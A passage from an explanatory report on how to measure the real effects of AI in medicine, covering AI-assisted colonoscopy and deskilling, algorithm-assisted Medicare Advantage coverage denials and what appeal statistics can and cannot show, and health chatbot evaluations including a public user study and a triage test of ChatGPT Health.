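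The adenoma detection rate has better support as a proxy than most. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite research that links higher rates to fewer later bowel cancers and fewer deaths. But a 3 mm adenoma counts the same as a 15 mm one. If software raises the rate mainly by finding tiny growths, the link with cancer may not hold for those additional findings.

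Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in small adenomas. The share of patients found to have an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share found to have one of 6–9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the overall detection rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

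Some of the extra findings have drawbacks. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of the research, reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps. Removing these growths adds laboratory costs and worry without preventing cancer. The review also says it is unclear whether finding more very small polyps reduces deaths, because long-term studies are lacking. A large study called ACCEPT may help settle whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

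Software can also help some doctors find larger polyps. Pedersen and colleagues measured how often doctors at three Norwegian clinics found a polyp of 5 mm or more. With AI, seven less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 39.5% of colonoscopies, up from 31.9% without it. Six experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it (26.7% against 28.3%).

### Doctors' skill without AI

Doctors who get used to AI may also change how they work when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in ACCEPT, before and after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

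The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reported, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In an eye-tracking study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes travelled less far over the screen when the software was running. One possible explanation for the fall is that doctors who have learned to wait for the software's highlighted box search less thoroughly when the software is off.

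The usual trials cannot detect this kind of harm because the same doctors often perform both the assisted and the unassisted examinations. Suppose a group of doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they used AI. A year after its introduction, they find them in 28% of patients with AI and 22% without. A randomized trial that year would show that AI raises detection by six percentage points, even though the doctors detect no more with AI than they did before its introduction, and detect less without it. Random assignment makes the two groups of patients comparable, but it cannot show how the doctors would have performed if they had never used AI.

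The Polish study avoids that problem by looking back to the period before AI, but it had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. Other changes could therefore have contributed to the fall. The doctors may have been busier, for example, or the patients examined without AI may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age or sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

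The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good few months tends to drop back towards its normal level, with or without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for a lasting effect of AI by comparing 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after using it. Among the experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Among the less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but most of that rise disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy.

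This result does not contradict the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unassisted colonoscopies, so a loss of skill could exist during regular use and fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian trainees were also gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. A loss of skill is plausible, but the evidence for it rests mainly on a single before-and-after comparison.

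It would matter most where doctors sometimes have to work without the software. In MASAI, Transpara failed to analyse the mammograms of 342 women in the AI group, so radiologists had to read them in the standard way.

MASAI has the same limitation as the colonoscopy trials, because the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, the standard group's results would have been worse and AI would have looked better than it was. As a rough check, the published figures show that radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group among the first 80,033 participants, and the final totals imply about 4.6 for the rest. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size. A better check would compare these radiologists with colleagues who had never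 used the software.

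## Denied insurance coverage and the appeals that reveal errors

An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for someone's care may never learn of the mistake, because it usually finds out only when the patient or a doctor appeals. By contrast, researchers can count most of the dangerous cancers that a screening programme misses, because doctors eventually diagnose them.

More than half of Americans on Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more money if it spends less on treatment. The insurer must cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare, but it can require *prior authorization*, which means it reviews a request for care before the patient receives it. Insurers use these reviews to avoid paying for unnecessary treatment.

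Much of the dispute over AI concerns *post-acute care*, the care people need after a hospital stay. In 2023 the average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in an inpatient rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Care at home is much cheaper, so an insurer can save thousands of dollars by sending someone home instead.

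### What is known about nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that has also handled requests for other insurers. If such a tool learns from the stays of earlier patients, its estimates will partly reflect how long insurers were willing to pay, much as the cost label in care management reflected who could get care.

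*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In a presentation from January 2022, a naviHealth coordinator completes nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, to determine the "optimal" place for post-acute care. This shows that the tool had a role in the process, but not how often reviewers followed it or whether they would have decided differently without it.

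UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the subcommittee that their automated tools could only approve requests, and that a physician had to make any final denial based on medical necessity. The subcommittee's staff replied that reviewers might still feel pressure to rubber-stamp a computer's recommendation.

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the plaintiffs allege that the nH Predict tool overrode doctors' decisions. Their complaint claimed that the tool had a 90% error rate, because insurers or judges reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth responded that the tool did not make coverage decisions and only helped staff tell families and care providers what support a patient might need.

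A federal judge ruled in 2025 that Medicare law overrode several of the claims, but he let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with members (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). The case therefore depends largely on who made the decisions, and a victory for the plaintiffs would not necessarily show how often nH Predict is wrong.

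In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on August 17, objected to a new defence UnitedHealth wanted to add more than a year after the deadline. By then the court had not yet decided whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts.

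### The rise in post-acute denials

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate subcommittee's staff. It was automating parts of its review process during those years. Insurers could suspend prior authorization early in the pandemic, which may have lowered the 2020 figure. But the company's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain the whole rise.

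When UnitedHealthcare tested one automated model in early 2021, staff found that reviews went faster and denials increased. The minutes of an internal meeting attributed the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If so, the model prevented some unnecessary stays. But a model that wrongly refused sick people would also have increased denials. Because either explanation is possible, the timing does not show that automation caused wrongful denials, and the company needed an independent review of patients' records to tell the two apart.

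CVS tested a predictive model designed to maximize approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests. In internal documents, the company called an approval a mistake when it thought it should have denied the request. A developer who counts errors this way is comparing the model with the insurer's judgement, so a wrongful denial does not count as an error if the insurer agrees with it.

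A stable denial rate can mislead because members may still be denied more often. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable from 2019 to 2022, but the number of requests it subjected to prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%. At a constant denial rate, that means about 12% more denials per member (1.575 ÷ 1.40 = 1.125).

### National counts of appeals

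Medicare Advantage insurers have to report their denials and appeals to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses these reports. Insurers denied 7.4% of prior authorization requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% (4.1 million) in 2024. Most were full denials, but some were partial, such as approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

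Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the 2024 denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, and the share was above 80% every year from 2019 through 2024. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people.

The reversals don't show that most denials are wrong, though people often read them that way. Nor could an insurer conclude that most of its denials are right because nobody contests nearly nine in ten of them.

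Suppose for now that every appeal ends with the right answer. Of 1,000 typical denials in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 115, and insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. The share of denials known to be wrong is therefore:

0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

No one reviewed the other 885 denials again. The total number of wrong denials depends almost entirely on how many of those were mistakes.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials, out of 1,000 | Error rate |
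|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 9.3% |
| 5% | 137 | 13.7% |
| 50% | 536 | 53.6% |
| 80.7%, as among appealed denials | 807 | 80.7% |
| All | 978 | 97.8% |

Every row is compatible with the national counts, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to about 98%. More years of the same data would not narrow the range.

Some people with the strongest cases don't appeal, because they are very ill and have nobody to help them, they pay for the care themselves, or they don't know that most appeals succeed. The true rate therefore may not be near the bottom of the range, even though people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

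The overturn rate can also change while the original decisions stay the same. If the insurer in this example made appeals easier, another 200 people with weaker cases might appeal, and 40 of them might win. The overturn rate would fall from 81% to 42% (133 of 315), even though the insurer had made the same mistakes and corrected more of them.

A low appeal rate doesn't show how often an insurer wrongly denies claims. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, so Kaiser reversed less than 1% of its denials. Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, may make few mistakes, but the figures would be the same if its members rarely contested bad decisions.

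Insurers may be able to predict who will appeal. According to the Senate subcommittee's staff, a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 and discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those the company would reverse. An insurer could use such predictions to withdraw weak denials before patients had to appeal. It could also use them to deny care mainly to patients who were unlikely to appeal, which would lower its appeal rate even as its error rate rose.

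### The Inspector General's audit

Estimating the error rate requires examining denials that nobody appealed. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It collected every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials, of which 247 were eligible for the study.

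Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked each case. If a case raised a question of medical necessity, a physician read the patient's records, and the reviewers counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed. They estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%).

That range is far narrower than 9% to 98%, and it comes from only 247 cases. The sample was informative because an unappealed denial was as likely to be included as an appealed one. Treating the overturn rate of more than 80% as the error rate for 2019 would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold.

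The audit also showed that the appeals process missed most wrongful denials. In 2.8% of all denials, the care met the coverage rules and the insurer reversed its decision within three months. In another 10.5%, the care met the rules but the denial still stood. These were about four in five of the wrongful denials. The insurers had reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed.

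One patient had a painful skin infection and bedsores, could stand for only a few minutes and could no longer walk with a rolling walker. The insurer refused to cover a skilled nursing facility and offered care at home instead, but reversed its decision on appeal. In another case, a woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that doctors needed to plan her treatment. Both cases would count as successful appeals in the national figures.

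Comparing the audit with the national counts suggests that some reversals do not correct an error. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials, about twice the audit's 2.8%. KFF notes that a request may have lacked required documents, so the insurer could reasonably deny it at first and approve it once the doctor sent them. The two sources cover different insurers and periods, and the audit's estimate could be as high as 5.7%, so the comparison is only suggestive. If some reversals do not correct errors, even the 9% lower bound for 2024 includes denials that were reasonable on the evidence the insurer had, although those patients still needed the care.

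Insurers argue, with some justification, that a denial was not necessarily improper just because the request met Medicare's rules. Some insurers in the sample had applied their own extra criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. CMS allowed such criteria if they did not contradict its rules, and HHS OIG could not always tell which ones were acceptable. A rule that took effect for 2024 coverage lets insurers use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, so more of these denials would now be improper.

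The 13.3% is also a share of denials. Insurers denied about 5% of requests in 2018, so wrongful denials may have been roughly 0.7% of all requests (0.05 × 0.133). Still, if every week of 2019 had been like the audited week, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests that year.

The audit is now old and did not record whether software had influenced a decision. Its sample was too small to estimate error rates by type of care, so the audit cannot show how often insurers wrongly deny the post-acute stays at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

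### Denials of post-acute care in 2024

HHS OIG published two reports on post-acute care in June 2026, using requests to 19 insurers from June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term acute care and inpatient rehabilitation. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, again on the assumption that appeals reach the right answer.

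| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible error rate among denials | Requests denied and later approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% | 2% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% | 7% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% | 8% |

A request for inpatient rehabilitation was more than three times as likely as one for skilled nursing to end in a denial that the insurer later reversed, because insurers denied a much larger share of rehabilitation requests. The 95% overturn rate for skilled nursing still attracted the most concern.

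KFF suggests that star ratings, a public measure of plan quality, may also contribute to the high rate. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to grant them. The same insurers upheld most denials for the other two types of facility, which suggests that the ratings don't fully explain the high rate. However, those stays cost more, so an insurer has more to gain from defending a denial.

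NaviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. That reversal rate is a good reason to examine naviHealth's decisions more closely, but it is not an error rate for nH Predict, because the figures do not identify which decisions involved the tool. NaviHealth may also have received requests for different kinds of patients than the insurers and other contractors did.

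Insurers denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled care, compared with 11% for everyone else. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out why.

### Harms outside the appeal figures

A patient can be harmed even when an appeal succeeds. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that appeals over skilled nursing took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more. Patients may spend that time in the hospital, where many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge, and may start rehabilitation late.

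A denial that nobody appeals is counted the same way whether the patient recovered at home, paid for the care privately, abandoned treatment, went back to hospital or died. If a patient dies during an appeal, neither the appeal rate nor the overturn rate records the death.

Admission figures also don't show how many patients enter a facility and then lose coverage too soon, a particular concern with a tool that predicts length of stay. These patients receive a notice that coverage is ending and appeal through a separate process. In 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana for records on post-acute denials. In their letter to Humana, printed in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they ask how many members won such an appeal and then received another notice. Patients who receive repeated notices can win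 every appeal and still go home early because they are tired of appealing.

In a 2023 American Medical Association survey cited by the Senate subcommittee's staff, 78% of physicians said that prior authorization sometimes led patients to abandon treatment, and 24% said it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. These percentages do not show how many patients were harmed, because a doctor who remembers one such event among thousands of requests counts the same as a doctor who sees one every month. The survey was also not limited to Medicare Advantage, and the association campaigns for less prior authorization.

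The senators' letter cites research that associates delays from needless denials with "measurable patient harm". Insurers do not deny requests at random, so this association has the same weakness as the one between quick responses to sepsis alerts and lower mortality. It would understate the harm if insurers mostly denied healthier patients. Researchers could make a fairer comparison if an insurer assigned similar requests to its reviewers more or less at random. They could then compare readmissions, deaths and the ability to live at home between patients assigned to stricter reviewers and those assigned to more lenient ones.

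### Public reporting from 2026

Since 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to publish prior authorization figures on their websites every year. The figures include the shares of requests that the insurer approved, denied, and approved after an appeal, and how long it took to decide. The public can compare insurers more easily, but the figures combine all services, so millions of routine approvals can hide a very high denial rate for rehabilitation.

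Comparing overall denial rates can also be unfair. KFF found that in 2024 UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate among the large insurers, at 12.8%, and Elevance had the lowest, at 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member, and Elevance received 3.0.

| Insurer | Requests per 100 members | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 12.8 |
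| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 12.8 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 35.7 |

The first three insurers issued almost the same number of denials per member. UnitedHealth had cut the number of services that need authorization, which spares doctors some paperwork but can raise the denial rate if the remaining requests are more contentious. An insurer that wanted to lower its published denial rate could require authorization for routine services that it always approves.

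CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for each plan and service, and it expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. KFF expects the data to take several years to become available. HHS OIG also wants CMS to regularly collect records of individual requests, including which contractor handled them. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject that recommendation. Such records would let auditors draw a new random sample and estimate the error rate separately for naviHealth, other contractors and insurers' own staff. To learn about nH Predict itself, auditors would also need to know when reviewers had seen its estimate.

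### WISeR and payment from averted spending

Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorization, but on January 1, 2026, CMS began testing more of it in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The test, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for joint and back pain.

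Technology companies review the requests using AI, and Medicare pays them partly from the spending they avert. Hospital groups and some members of Congress object that this gives the companies a reason to refuse care. CMS points out that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, that doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and that the companies' pay also depends on quality measures. The test excludes emergency care.

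The safeguards make it harder to refuse care wrongly, but averted spending is still a poor measure of waste. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 requests for a $5,000 treatment and refuses 200, of which 150 are unnecessary and 50 are for patients who need the treatment. Doctors resubmit and win approval for 20 of those 50. The company has averted $900,000 of spending, but $150,000 of that comes from 30 people who went without care they needed. A patient who needs the treatment but gives up on the request adds as much to the total as one who never needed it.

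CMS could estimate that part of the savings by having independent physicians review a random sample of refusals, including requests that nobody resubmitted. Because the test covers only six states, researchers can also use Medicare claims to compare patients there with similar patients elsewhere, and check whether people who went without a treatment later needed more emergency or hospital care. Other differences between the states could distort that comparison, but it would include what happened to patients after a refusal.

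## Health chatbots: exam scores and what people do with the advice

A health chatbot gives its advice directly to the person with the symptoms, who must decide whether to stay at home, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Sepsis alerts and insurance reviews usually go through a clinician before they affect a patient. About one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) cite in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (LLMs are large language models).

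Developers often cite exam scores as evidence that a chatbot knows medicine. MedQA, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, takes its questions from medical licensing exams, and language models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams. But an exam question contains the facts a doctor needs and offers a short list of answers, while someone at home has to work out which symptoms to mention and what to do about the reply.

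### A randomized test with the public

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

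The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer was correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, and wrong guesses did not lower the score.

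When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did better at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%:

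chatbot users' odds: at most 0.345 ÷ 0.655 = 0.53

control group's odds: at most 0.53 × 1.76 = 0.93, or 48%

The four groups showed no clear difference in their choice of action. Across all of them, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

With real illnesses, choosing the right action would probably have mattered more than naming the condition, because a patient with a dangerous headache needs to reach a hospital even if they don't know the cause. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the chatbots failed to help than that they did harm. Participants' opinions would not have revealed this failure, since GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions.

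### Where the information was lost

The researchers also checked whether each conversation mentioned a relevant condition, so it is possible to see how much was lost at each step.

| Share with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

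Much of the first loss came from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Patients also leave out such details when they talk to doctors, but doctors know which questions to ask to get them.

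The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more detail. In two others it focused on a minor term in the person's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation the model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in Britain.

In one alarming example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in similar words. GPT-4o told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency, but the wrong advice may have resulted from this missing detail, which GPT-4o could have brought out with one question.

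The second loss happened after the model had made a correct suggestion. In conversations where a relevant condition came up, people named one in their final answer at most about half the time (34.5 ÷ 68.6 = 50%). The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two people said their choice was partly due to how human the chatbot seemed, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

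A chatbot's manner might affect whether people follow its advice, but manner is hard to measure. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) had two raters score the longest conversations about two of the scenarios, using an instrument for assessing how doctors talk to patients. When a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted the silence as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

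Bean and colleagues then asked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's score with how well the people who used it performed. The models nearly always scored higher, which is unsurprising because the tasks differ. More importantly, the exam scores were largely unrelated to which scenarios people found difficult. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

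Some scenarios had few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), so their exam scores were imprecise, and this alone would weaken any correlation. Three models are also too few to establish whether a model with a higher exam score helps its users more. The table above gives some reason to doubt that it does, since Llama 3 did best with the full scenarios but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation.

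*Simulated users* are a more ambitious substitute. A language model plays the patient, talks to the chatbot under test and then answers the same questions a human participant would. This costs much less than recruiting people, and developers can repeat it whenever they change the chatbot. Bean and colleagues ran 300 of these conversations. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and instructed it to use short, everyday language.

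The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and chose the right action in 57.3%. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose the wrong one. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real people did only about two or three points better. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a scenario had no relationship to real people's success.

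A likely reason is that a language model cannot easily imitate a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter. The researchers tested only one model as the patient, with one set of instructions, so a simulator based on real conversations, with their omissions and odd questions, might do better. Developers would still have to compare it with human participants before relying on it. Simulated patients can already expose some faults, since a chatbot that fails with a clear and cooperative patient will probably fail with a confused one.

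### How far the results apply

Nobody in the experiment was ill. A person with real chest pain can say where it hurts without rereading a scenario, and has a stronger reason to pay attention than someone earning £2.25 for a study. But fear and pain could make people worse at describing their symptoms. The scenarios covered common conditions that the NHS website explains well, so chatbots might compare more favourably with a search engine for rare conditions. A single short conversation also cannot show harms that build up over weeks of use.

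The models Bean and colleagues tested are now old. Newer ones do better on medical benchmarks and may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expected benchmark scores to rise but considered it unclear whether users would benefit. Neither their results nor a 2026 chatbot's exam score shows whether people would do as badly with that chatbot.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

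On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. OpenAI had developed it alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark for health AI, which scores a model's answers and includes emergency triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) independently tested the product in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Their test involved no human users and, like HealthBench, scored the model's answers.

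The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three doctors had set the correct level for each scenario, and they agreed closely.

The result that attracted the most attention was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses about only two medical problems, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies and found no such errors.

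| Emergency | Responses | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Both, as in the headline figure | 64 | 33 (52%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 (0%) |
| All six | 192 | 33 (17%) |

The error rate is 52% or 17% depending on which emergencies are in the denominator. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails real patients, because the researchers did not choose the scenarios to match the emergencies people ask about. The 192 responses are also to variations on six problems, so they contain much less information than responses to 192 separate cases would.

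The asthma result is still worrying. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In all 33 errors, the advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects to the researchers' prompt, which required a single letter from A to D and a numerical confidence score, and prohibited clarifying questions. Language models may behave differently when they have to choose a letter than when they answer freely. The paper reports that in open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can examine, features associated with medical content were active while the models processed the patient's story but inactive when they chose the letter.

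Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a free-form answer might have included more hedging, such as advice to go to hospital if the breathing got worse. But they consider their test conservative, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as Bean and colleagues found. Their own data partly undercut this argument, since users who supply less information may get more urgent advice. For minor complaints, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 95% of cases without laboratory results and other findings, compared with 34% with them. In the emergencies, it recommended too little care in 47% of cases without the findings and 56% with them, though that difference could easily be chance.

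ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. The study also found that this banner appeared in all 16 responses to a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 when the same message also included normal laboratory results. The objection about format does not explain this difference, because both versions required an answer in the same format.

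*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* had more reassuring results. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each recommended the emergency department for all five of its emergency cases, while the NHS's online symptom checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, an acute form of glaucoma. The cases included a stroke and sepsis, so the chatbots' results are consistent with their good results on textbook emergencies. But five cases are too few to establish that a tool is safe. A chatbot that recognized only 60% of emergencies would get all five right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078).

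Tests like these also don't measure what people do next. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which 53% of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or not needed to go, but a triage score would be the same whether or not patients followed the advice.

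### An AI aid for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Each time an officer finishes part of a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to the model and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge the warning but can ignore the advice.

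Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Doctors reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error was about 50% with the tool and 57% without it.

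GPT-4o had not helped the British participants, but these clinicians had several advantages. They examined the patient and recorded vital signs, so the model had better information. The tool checked the record automatically, so nobody had to think of the right question. The clinicians were also trained to judge its suggestions, although training does not guarantee that people use AI well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

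The way the clinic introduced the tool also mattered. At first, clinicians with and without AI Consult left red warnings unresolved in a similar share of visits, about 35–40%. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and their rate fell to 20%. Treatment errors were twice as common in visits that ended with a red treatment warning as in those that ended with a green one (68% against 34%), so the measure had some validity. But a clinician under pressure to clear warnings might do so by rewording a note.

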